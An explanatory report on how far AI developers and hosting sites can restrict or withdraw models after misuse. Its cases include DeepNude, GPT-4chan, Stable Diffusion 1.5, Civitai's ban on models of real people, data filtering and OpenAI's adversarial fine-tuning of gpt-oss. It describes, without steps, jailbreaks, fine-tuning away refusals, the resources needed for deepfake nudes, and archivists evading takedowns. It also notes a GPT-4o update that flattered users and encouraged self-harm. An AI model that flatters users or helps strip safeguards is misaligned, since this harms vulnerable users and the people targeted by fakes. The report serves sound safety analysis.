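# Restricting public access to a powerful AI tool after misuse: what can and cannot be taken back

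## Which kinds of AI release can be taken back?

Developers sometimes limit or end public access to an artificial intelligence (AI) tool after people have used it to do harm. How much this achieves depends largely on how they released the tool. An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data, and its weights are the numbers, set during training, that store what it learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A hosted model runs only on servers that the developer or its partners control, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download.

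Misuse here means "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes" (Anderljung and Hazell, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, 2023). This definition excludes accidents and model errors.

### One misuse, two kinds of release

Suppose a man wants to turn a colleague's social media photo into a fake nude. People make such images with both hosted commercial models and open models on their own machines, according to *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of how fake intimate images come about online.

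When someone asks a hosted model to alter a photograph for a harmful purpose, the photograph and the request go to the developer's servers, where the model runs. Safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, may block the job. One is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Another is training the model itself to refuse. The user may still get the picture by finding a jailbreak, a way of phrasing the request that gets past the safeguards. But the developer can keep a record of the request. It can also close the user's account, adjust the classifier so that the same phrasing fails for every user, cap the number of pictures one person can make, or turn off photograph editing altogether. It cannot delete a picture the user has already saved.

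Suppose someone who wants to make fake nudes downloads an open-weight model. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users request such images, and found that most of the fakes were made with open models. The Stable Diffusion family of image generators accounted for 42.4% of the fully synthetic images, and the open video generator Wan for 66.5% of the videos. One photograph of the target is now enough. SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model, needs a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have, while Wan2.1 needs 24. If the results are disappointing, the user can fine-tune the model, which means training it further to add a skill or weaken a safeguard. The Oxford Internet Institute found that fitting a generator to one person's likeness could take as few as 20 images, a consumer-grade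 computer and 15 minutes.

The developer of an open-weight model will probably never learn that someone is misusing it, and there is no account to close. The developer can publish a new version with stronger safeguards, but the misuser has no reason to install it. The safeguards in the version he has may not delay him for long. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion could disable the safety filter by removing a few lines of code. The licence may forbid what he is doing, but Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that such terms are hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. Removing the file from the site where he found it may stop the next person who looks there, but his own copy will still work.

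### The steps between closed and open

Most AI releases fall somewhere between a model that no outsider can use and a file that anyone can download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Irene Solaiman works at Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing models.

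In the most closed kind of release, only the developer's own staff use the model, as with Google's image generator Imagen when Solaiman wrote. The next step is to let selected partners use the model on the developer's servers. A public app, such as the image generator Midjourney, lets anyone type a request and get a result, but do little else. A programming interface (API) lets customers' own software send requests to the model, so they can build products on it. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model without receiving its weights. In more open releases, the developer distributes the weights. A gated download requires the developer to approve each applicant first, while an open download is available to anyone. Fully open releases also include the training data and code, as the research collective EleutherAI's release of its language model GPT-J did.

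Solaiman treats the choice between gated and public access as separate from the technical choice of how to release a model, so a developer can limit either a hosted model or a download to approved users. Gating works much better for a hosted model because the host can later revoke a user's access. Approved downloaders may pass the file to colleagues, and the developer cannot fully track this sharing. Solaiman still considers gating a download a useful barrier. Kapoor and colleagues are more sceptical. They cite the March 2023 release of Meta's language model LLaMA 1 as a demonstration that limits on who may download are hard to enforce, so the weights may in effect be public.

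Restricted access means offering a model only to selected or vetted users. Staged release means widening access in steps and deciding at each step whether to go further. Solaiman gives staged release its own level on the scale, though it is a schedule for moving between levels. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while studying possible harms. Stability AI tried something similar with Stable Diffusion in 2022, starting with a hosted version, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

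A developer can release the weights of a closed model at any time, but nobody can close the model again afterward. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight releases. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the break in the release scale where weights become public. For recall, the break seems better placed one step earlier, at the gated download, because a developer has no more control over an approved recipient's copy than over a stranger's. Gated and public releases differ in how many copies exist and whether their holders would cooperate with a recall.

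A hosted model's capabilities can also spread beyond its developer's control. A rival can copy some of them without access to the weights through distillation, which means training its own model on the hosted model's answers. Someone could also steal the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

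### The levers of a host

Toby Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compares hosting to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The user gets to use the model as a tool but does not receive the information needed to rebuild or alter it. That is why the host can change its mind. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can go on doing after release, and note that a developer loses each of these levers over every copy that someone downloads. Grouped into five, they look like this:

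| Lever | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Watching use | The host sees requests, looks for patterns of abuse and investigates them | Lost: by default the developer sees nothing |
| Limiting volume | The host caps requests per user or per hour | Lost: the user's own hardware sets the only limit |
| Banning accounts | The host blocks abusers, or admits only approved customers | Lost: running the copy takes no account |
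| Changing safeguards | One update covers every user | Lost, unless the user chooses to install the new version |
| Ending service | The model stops for everyone | Lost: removing the file only prevents new downloads from that site |

Hosts can restrict a model in fairly precise ways. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how developers should respond to incidents, covers measures such as reducing how much text a model can process at once, cutting off its access to web browsing and other software, and ending customers' ability to fine-tune it. In one of the paper's hypothetical incidents, the developer caps requests per hour for everyone except customers it has already approved as safety-critical, such as emergency services.

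Developers' responses tend to combine several measures. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, discovered that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic also disabled two models for all customers worldwide in June 2026 after a US export directive, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

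The right-hand column of the table is a little too pessimistic for some open-weight models. Safeguards that developers train into a model are part of the file people download, and Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or the motive to remove them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device. Tse and colleagues argue that, for the largest models, the cost of computing power and expertise concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. People without such hardware can pay companies to run open models for them. Those companies know which models they are running, so a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. The case of the man with the photograph is hard partly because his model is small enough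 to run at home.

The controls that developers keep over closed models can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Developers regularly retire these models, which Kapoor and colleagues note has made research that used them harder to reproduce. When AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face's investigators found that the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged their work as an attack and blocked it. They used open-weight models instead, CBS News reported.

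### Three meanings of "the genie is out of the bottle"

If a developer hosts a model instead of releasing its weights, it can restrict access without leaving behind copies that nobody can recall. Hosting doesn't undo harm that has already happened or make people forget what they learned from the model, so those problems need separate answers. People often argue that restricting an AI tool is pointless once the public has had it, but this argument treats all three problems as one.

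A model can't be recalled once its files have spread. Nageswaran writes in *Open weight AI has already diffused across the world*, "A file that sits on 10,000 computers is beyond recall." Bengio and colleagues still call removing a model from the main download sites a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Cui and colleagues studied the archive through which 4chan users shared nearly all their sexually explicit models. They found that 63.0% of the models there had disappeared at least once from the site that first carried them but were still available for download.

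Cutting off access to a tool does not undo harm already done, however the developer released it. The colleague's picture may keep circulating after the model that made it is switched off, whether that model was hosted or downloaded. Noelle Martin, an Australian woman who found fake pornography of herself through an image search, spent years asking websites to take it down. Some never answered, and others removed it only for it to reappear, Fortune (2023) reported. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" in which someone acquires a capability, then causes harm with it, and others respond. Access controls act on the capability, taking down pictures limits the harm, and prosecuting their maker is a response to it. A host that cuts off access can therefore prevent new pictures, and the sooner it acts, the more it can prevent. By one estimate that Cui and colleagues cite, users of the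 hosted tool Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

Knowledge is the hardest of these to take back. Shevlane observes that whoever shares information cannot later revoke it, and that recipients can easily pass it on. This also applies to hosted models, because their answers are information. Someone who learned a laboratory technique from a model still knows it after their account is closed.

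The effect of withdrawing a model depends on what else a person needs to misuse it. Cui and colleagues found two guides that take a reader with no background in machine learning from installing the software to refining the finished image or video. The guides would remain if every model they mention were deleted, but a reader couldn't make images or video from them without a model. Biology may be different. Nageswaran argues that most of the knowledge behind a pathogen has long been in books and papers, and that the difficulty of using it protected people, because it took training, tacit skill, and trial and error. A capable model reduces that difficulty by helping with each failed step. If this is right, withdrawing a hosted model restores some of the difficulty. But people keep what they have learned, so withdrawal does less to stop someone who has already got past the hard part.

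### Restriction and withdrawal

Restriction means narrowing who may use a tool or what it will do, while it stays in service. Withdrawal means ending access to a tool, or removing its files from the place where the developer published them. For example, a host restricts its model by banning an account or blocking a type of request, and withdraws it by shutting it down for everyone. Withdrawal can break the products that customers have built on the model and drive those customers to a competitor, which is why *Deployment Corrections* sets out many narrower options. A host can reverse either decision later.

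Restricting or withdrawing a model has much less effect when its weights are open. The developer can restrict later downloads by asking people to register, or withdraw the model by deleting its page, but neither changes anything for people who already have the file.

Either measure can work fully as intended and still leave the amount of misuse roughly unchanged if users have a substitute, meaning another model or method that gives them about the same capability. The developer of a hosted image tool may refuse the man with the photograph and close his account. If he then downloads an open-weight model, he can keep making the pictures, and no developer will be able to see it.

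## What survives when a published model is withdrawn?

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models have "no undo button". Since 2019, developers and hosting sites have tried to undo several releases. None of these attempts got the files back, but some made them harder to find. The best evidence of this comes from 2025, when Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned a whole class of them.

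### Four withdrawals and a leak

DeepNude was an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Its maker, an anonymous programmer who went by "Alberto", released it to the public for Windows and Linux on June 23, 2019, according to Mic's *An app that makes deepfake nudes was shut down by its creator*. Buyers paid $50 for a version without the large watermark. The paid version still stamped the word "fake" on each picture, but anyone could crop that out. Motherboard, a technology news site, reported on the app on June 26, and Alberto announced the next day that he was ending it (Cole, 2019, *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline*). He cited overloaded servers and the likelihood of misuse.

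The maker of DeepNude withdrew the app four days after releasing it, but he did not expect the withdrawal to be complete. "Surely some copies of DeepNude will be shared on the web," he wrote in a statement quoted by Thalen in *GitHub bans copies of 'DeepNude' app that undresses women in photos*. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, began banning copies posted there, but others kept spreading elsewhere. On July 15, more than two weeks after the withdrawal, Poynter (2019) reported that the code was still available on a popular code-hosting site.

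Hugging Face withdrew the language model GPT-4chan in 2022 against its maker's wishes. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, had fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on posts from 4chan's politics board, then used it to run bots that wrote more than 30,000 posts there in a few days, according to The Gradient. He also published the model on Hugging Face, where visitors could try it in a browser. The company at first switched off the browser feature but left the model available to download. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database that the model's page carried clear warnings and that researchers would gain from testing such a model. Critics objected that people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times and that the company should remove it before it did more harm. Hugging Face then blocked all downloads. The Algorithmic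 Bridge reported that the company also looked for a way to give access only to researchers, but could find no licence or gate that would guarantee research use.

Copies of GPT-4chan remained available after Hugging Face blocked access to the model. In October 2024, the *GPT-4chan* page in the manual for text-generation-webui, a program for running language models at home, still had instructions for users who had obtained the model elsewhere. It is less clear how much this matters. On the model's page, *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, one commenter challenged critics to name a harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words did not. The argument is strong in this case because GPT-J and 4chan's posts were both public, so someone with modest skill could have repeated the fine-tuning.

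In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them, but within about a week someone had posted a link to the files on 4chan. Rejecting all new applicants from that day would not have prevented any of the copies that followed. Licences offered little more protection for the open-weight models Meta released later. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

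Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the most instructive case because the model remained publicly available after it was withdrawn. The company Runway published this image generator on Hugging Face in 2022 and deleted the page in 2024, for reasons that are uncertain. A group of AI safety experts wrote in IEEE Spectrum that they had been asking companies why they hosted a model that may have learned from real images of child sexual abuse, and that Runway's model disappeared "seemingly in response to our questions". *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data of the early Stable Diffusion models as weakly curated web images that included a substantial amount of pornography and abuse material.

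By September 2024 a community account on Hugging Face was offering the same files. When a user called aki0327 complained in the site's forum that Runway's page now returned an error, someone pointed to the community copy. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), written after the removal, put the model's downloads at more than 3 million a month. Download counts on such sites include repeat downloads by the same people and programs, so the number of users is smaller. Even so, the removal did not noticeably interrupt the supply. Runway had withdrawn its own page, but Hugging Face was hosting the copy and could have removed it, as it had removed GPT-4chan. The continued supply therefore should not be blamed on the irreversibility of open weights.

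Google's withdrawal of Gemma in 2025 was narrower and was not a response to misuse. Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma 3, an open-weight language model, had defamed her by inventing news stories about her. On October 31 Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. According to VentureBeat, Google said that Gemma was meant for developers but other people had been using it there to ask factual questions. Gemma remained available through Google's programming interface, and its weights stayed public. One model in the Gemma family is small enough to run on a phone. Blackburn had wanted AI companies to shut models down until they could control them, and by that standard Google did very little. But removing Gemma from AI Studio probably did reduce the number of casual users who relied on it for facts, which was Google's stated aim.

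### Derived models, pictures and know-how

Files that users have made from the model remain, as well as copies of the original. Most people who customise an image generator do so with an adapter, a small file of extra weights trained on pictures of one person, style or act. The user loads it alongside the large base model, which stays unchanged. An adapter doesn't work without its base model, so if every copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had vanished, the adapters made for it would have stopped working. Since copies remained, the withdrawal affected none of these adapters. Some users also share checkpoints, which are complete modified models and need no base model.

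Hawkins and colleagues found that by the end of 2024, Civitai had 34,439 derived models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", four fifths of them adapters. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times, or about 430 times each on average. Nearly all the models that the researchers examined by hand depicted women, and not all of the targets were famous. One had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

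*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) reports a broader count of 23,947 image models, found on eight hosting sites, that were advertised for purposes at least one of the sites prohibits or restricts. Most make pornography or copy commercial characters, and only 935 openly advertise the likeness of real people, so the total is not a count of tools for abusing someone. Of the 22,135 whose makers disclosed the base model, 4,812 (about 22%) were built on the first two generations of Stable Diffusion, the family that includes Runway's deleted model. The count runs to May 2026, well over a year after the deletion. Many of those 4,812 models must be older than the deletion, but they were still on offer.

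Pictures and text also remain. Kilcher kept logs of how 4chan users had responded to the bots and offered the logs to other researchers. On a sex forum, a 27-year-old woman in Singapore found a nude version of a photograph she had taken months earlier with her clothes on. Poynter linked the picture to DeepNude, and shutting down the app could not remove it. Generated images can also be used to train new models. Wang and colleagues examined the training data disclosed by makers of the models in their study. Of the eleven datasets whose sources were described, four consisted of images from existing generators.

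Know-how also survives, and much of it does not depend on any one model. Early misuse of Stable Diffusion largely targeted celebrities, according to Kamachee and colleagues. But in September 2022, a month after the first version came out, a technique called DreamBooth let people teach a generator someone's appearance from three to five photographs. Volunteers added simple interfaces and ready-made settings, and dozens of "nudifier" apps followed. Withdrawing the first Stable Diffusion model in 2023 would have left all of that in place for use with the next one.

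Much of this knowledge passes from person to person. *It Takes a Forum* tracked 391 named users of a 4chan thread about sexual fakes over 165 days in 2025. Seventy-one of them moved from talking or asking to posting their own fakes, and 40 of those had previously interacted with users who taught others. Keen beginners are more likely to ask for help, so this does not prove that the teaching caused them to start posting. Many of the guides the researchers read were no longer accessible when they submitted the paper, although users had been reposting the links in every new thread.

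### What happened after Civitai's ban

Each of the withdrawals described so far concerned a single tool, but Civitai removed a whole class of models at once, many of which researchers had already counted. In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the site banned several kinds of extreme content. It also stopped people from earning money with material depicting real people and made that material harder to find, as described in 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May it banned models of real people outright. The site cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

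Users began copying models as soon as the first change took effect on April 23. In Wang and colleagues' collection from an archive that indexes material from other sites, 79% of the models dated April had come from Civitai on April 24. The archive publishes no content policy. By May 2026 it listed 997 models that Civitai had removed, 12% of all the models the researchers found there. Cui and colleagues found a much higher share, 63%, on the archive that 4chan users rely on. The difference may arise because they counted only models that users had linked to, and people have most reason to share an archive link when the original is gone.

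The May announcement gave uploaders a short grace period before the deletions, which also gave other people time to save the files. Users organised on the chat service Discord and wrote software to copy models in bulk. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of Civitai's models of real people were on Hugging Face, most of them depicting female celebrities. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models, according to the researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, so about one in ten had verifiably reappeared on a single large site within a few months. The real share of surviving models is probably higher. Wagner and Cetinic's *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that copies may also remain on people's own machines or circulate in private channels, where they can't be counted.

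Surviving copies are of little use to people who cannot find them, and models of real people do seem to have become harder to find. Those on Hugging Face had names like "Test model", so searching for a celebrity would not turn them up. In July 2025 a 4chan user quoted in *It Takes a Forum* complained that since the ban people had needed to make new private adapters, and that none could be found for two particular women. Another reported that one well-regarded maker now shared work only through torrents, because he was American. The guides in that thread linked to 156 adapters depicting 141 women, whereas Civitai alone had openly listed tens of thousands.

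The drop from 34,439 celebrity models on one site in 2024 to the 935 that Wang and colleagues found on eight sites in 2026 also suggests that the ban made such models harder to find. The gap doesn't measure the ban's effect, though, because one study counted by tag and the other by keyword search followed by automatic classification. Some uploaders may also have stopped describing their models honestly, but that too would make the models harder to find.

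It is much less clear that the ban reduced the number of fakes. The best evidence on activity is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), which covers the period when the US Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent, and MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for deepfake pornography, closed. Activity moved to other sites, with no sign of an overall slowdown. Within a year, each of the three sites in the study had recorded more posts and more contributors than MrDeepfakes did in its seven years. MrDeepfakes had opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018. The study measured posts on sites for sharing fakes, so it cannot isolate the effect of Civitai's ban, but its results make it hard to argue that the new law, the closure and the ban on models together shrank the practice.

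A change in technique may explain why fakes of real people did not become scarcer when the models did. Users need an adapter for one person when the generator has to learn a face from many photographs, but a video generator now needs only one photograph. The Civitai ban therefore removed models that many users no longer needed. It probably helped celebrities, the subjects of most of the banned models, more than private individuals, who made up 56% of the targets in Cui and colleagues' collection.

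*It Takes a Forum* also reports a brief rise in mentions of tools and models on 4chan in July and August 2025. The researchers suggest that some sharing moved there from Civitai, but the rise came two months after the ban and may have had other causes.

### Age, hardware and hosting sites

Withdrawn models lose some of their appeal over time. The user ZXC172, who re-uploaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 as an archive copy, described it as several major generations behind. Downloads of the main model on the community account's *SD v1.5* page on Hugging Face fell by more than a third, from 3.77 million in one saved version of the page to 2.36 million in a later one. The most common base model in Wang and colleagues' collection is now Illustrious, a newer family derived from SDXL.

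A withdrawn model becomes outdated, but this is weak comfort because a better open model has usually replaced it. When Black Forest Labs released its open generator Flux in August 2024, uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped. By December, 44% of the Flux adapters that Hawkins and colleagues examined there depicted real people. Ageing reduces misuse only if the successors are safer or harder to get, and even then the effect depends on the harm. A fake nude from a 2022 model can humiliate someone as badly as one from a 2026 model, if it looks real enough to the people who see it. A model that helps attackers find software flaws probably becomes less useful to them sooner, because defenders get newer models too.

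Hardware is a more serious obstacle, at least for the largest models, but image and video tools show how that obstacle can be reduced. Generating a short clip through one commercial service costs about 17 times as much as generating an image, and Cui and colleagues think the hardware needed for video keeps many users making still images instead. Yet one of the guides they found explains how to cut the time needed to generate a clip on a home computer from 50 minutes to five. The 4chan guides include instructions for renting graphics processors online. Two companies that run open models for customers offered 3,930 of the models in Wang and colleagues' study. This restores some control, because the companies can switch off a model for all their customers even if other people still have copies of the file.

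Kamachee and colleagues argue for such points of control. A few developers make the models behind most fakes, and a few sites distribute most of the modified versions, while the people who make the fakes are far too many to police one by one. They argue that friction reduces harm even when determined users get through. Hosting sites have kept some models out by checking uploads in advance. Civitai prohibited photorealistic models of minors well before its 2025 bans, and reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for making child abuse images. Hawkins and colleagues found no photorealistic models of minors in their study, although they found thousands of other models that seemed to go against the spirit of the site's rules. Cui and colleagues conclude that sites should focus on stopping harmful models before publication, since deleting them afterwards achieves much less. The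 Civitai archive drive supports this conclusion, because advance notice of a deletion encourages people to copy the models.

App stores and payment firms can act on the services built from these models. According to *It Takes a Forum*, investigators have identified more than 100 nudification apps in Apple's and Google's stores, which the companies could remove. Payment processors got Civitai to change its rules within weeks, after years of critical reporting had failed to. But their influence depends on a site's need for money, so card companies probably have little power over a 4chan board where people make fakes for one another for free.

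Most files in the archive that took in Civitai's models could still be removed, because the archive does not store them itself. Wang and colleagues followed its links to Hugging Face and found 3,820 model files in 942 collections, uploaded by only 424 accounts. Most collections had no description, so they are hard to spot for a site that relies heavily on user reports. Someone with a list of the banned models can find them much more easily. 404 Media's reporter found the 5,000 reposted models using a spreadsheet from Wagner and Cetinic, which included each file's hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents.

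Wang and colleagues propose that hosting sites share such fingerprints, so that a model banned on one site can be recognised on the others. A fingerprint matches only exact copies, so someone can evade it by altering the file slightly. But the archivists were trying to preserve the files exactly, so the method should work quite well for these models. It is less certain whether Hugging Face would want to use it. Its rules prohibit content published without the consent of the people it represents, and Hawkins and colleagues think that models of real people probably break these rules. 404 Media found nothing in the same policy that explicitly forbids such models, and Hugging Face did not answer its questions.

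## Can an open-weight model be made safer before publication, since it cannot be recalled?

Hosting sites can slow the spread of a harmful model, but its files are already public by the time they act. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then went back to the earlier version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model downloaded more than 3 million times a month. If that model had turned out to have the same fault, OpenAI could not have reversed the release.

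A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights. This helps honest companies that want one, but a misuser will not run it. Any remaining protection must be in the weights themselves, and Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. On this view, a precaution succeeds if it makes misuse laborious enough to deter most people. Developers have tried leaving dangerous material out of training, testing how harmful skilled people could make the model, and training safeguards to resist later tampering.

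### Leaving dangerous material out

Nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how far this holds by training several language models from scratch, identical except for their training text. They wanted to keep out biology relevant to weapons. As a harmless stand-in for that knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering.

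The researchers first had a separate language model list key terms from 24,453 biology documents. A program then searched the training text for those terms, and about 92% of documents contained too few of them to need further checking. The rest could go to a classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, which separated the worrying documents from ordinary biology. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In their strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.

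The team's unfiltered model answered about half the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, when guessing would give a quarter. But always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so the team built harder versions of the test. On one that prevents models from comparing the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology, with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models resisted this further training more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after their original training.

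These were small models, with 6.9 billion weights each, and they were weak even for their size. WMDP-Bio tests facts, and making a weapon takes much more than facts. Some evidence suggests that filtering works better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for something dangerous and compared models across a wide range of sizes. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a page with one medical sentence lost only that sentence. Their largest filtered model was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent was only about one-thirtieth. But their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, so it was far smaller than the models that worry people most.

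Filtering can also fail. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full amount, and found no substantial difference in biology. The most likely explanation is that half of a large body of text is still enough to learn from. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly all matching text, including a lot of harmless biology. Casper and colleagues warn that comparisons are difficult because developers rarely publish how much they filtered.

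Developers could also combine filtering with training that pushes the model away from the unwanted subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) again used medicine as the subject and interspersed these steps with ordinary training on filtered text. Restoring the medical knowledge to a model with a billion weights then took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

For models trained on biological sequences instead of text, filtering the training data is already the usual safeguard. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants, and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Until recently, nobody had tested how much work it would take to add the missing knowledge back to a filtered model, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering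 in Protein Language Models* (2026).

Filtering training data seems to work better for removing precise knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers trained models on text with toxic language removed, and these models were sometimes easier to provoke than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive, whereas the steps of a laboratory procedure appear in only a small part of its training text. Filtering would probably achieve less against fake nudes than it does in biology, because pornography for training a generator is easy to find.

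### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Cybersecurity is a harder case than biology because attack and defence use so many of the same skills. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large language model whose weights it planned to publish by November 4. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had outscored the open-weight model that led on hacking tasks in June, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. Moonshot removed hacking material from the text it used midway through training and from the practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error, but kept general programming, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

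Moonshot then used its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws to compare the model with a similar version trained without these measures. The filtered model scored 81.0% and the other 90.5%, The Indian Express reported. If the scores are shares of tasks completed, the filtered model failed twice as many. It still did better than its predecessor, so releasing it would give the public a more capable hacking tool than before, though a less capable one than the unfiltered version.

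This effect is far smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues achieved in biology, and it is unclear how much larger it could have been. A model that writes software well has learned much of what it needs to find mistakes in software. Moonshot could probably have reduced the score further by removing more programming material, but programming is a large part of why people want the model. The comparison also covers only the model as Moonshot trained it, not how quickly a skilled user could teach it the rest.

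### Testing the worst case

Developers usually test an open model in the form they intend to publish, and often report how reliably it refuses harmful requests. Those results are a poor guide to how the model will behave after publication, because a misuser can fine-tune the refusals away. Toh and Jain argue that a safety test on the original model is weak evidence about the versions other people make from it.

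OpenAI therefore made its own harmful versions of gpt-oss before it released the model in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker who had technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. They used the company's best training methods. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. The team did not release any of these versions.

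The researchers judged the results against OpenAI's internal scale of danger. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what is otherwise available, in making a known biological threat. OpenAI had decided that its hosted model o3 was below that level. On OpenAI's biology tests, the harmful version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on all the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI and found the two models about equal on average.

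The training did much less for hacking. On professional-level security puzzles, the model's improvement was small enough to be due to chance. On simulated computer networks, which required chaining together the steps of an intrusion, every model scored zero unless testers gave hints. Most failures had little to do with security knowledge. For example, the model managed its time badly or gave up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. This might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but an intruder who needs to stay unnoticed on a live system can't try hundreds of times.

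OpenAI published the weights partly because of these results. The harmful version generally scored below o3, and on most of the biology tests at least one other open model scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what people could do in biology but would not advance the frontier much. They thought they had probably overstated the difference, because they had not given the other open models the same harmful training.

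The argument from small differences gets weaker each time a developer uses it. If each company compares its model only with the last one someone else published, a series of small steps can lead to a dangerous model without any single release looking reckless. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. Their test also dates from 2025, and people can combine the same gpt-oss weights with better software and training data than OpenAI had then.

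A more basic problem is that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe, as the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026, in remarks quoted by Zhang. A team that fails to make a model harmful may not have tried hard enough, or may have tried the wrong thing. OpenAI's effort was unusually serious, with more money and skill than most attackers have, so its result is good evidence about what most attackers could do but weaker evidence about what a government could do.

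### Safeguards that resist tampering

Developers add most safeguards after a model's main training, when they train it to refuse some requests or try to make it "unlearn" a subject. O'Brien and colleagues think that such methods rarely change the model's underlying knowledge, so a little more training can bring the knowledge back. Researchers have been trying for several years to make these protections withstand further training.

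Circuit breaking, one of the better methods, scrambles the model's internal processing when dangerous material comes up. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, it worked well on unaltered models, and on multiple-choice questions it suppressed the unwanted biology knowledge better than filtering did. But it quickly became ineffective when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary text unrelated to biology. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard without intending to or noticing.

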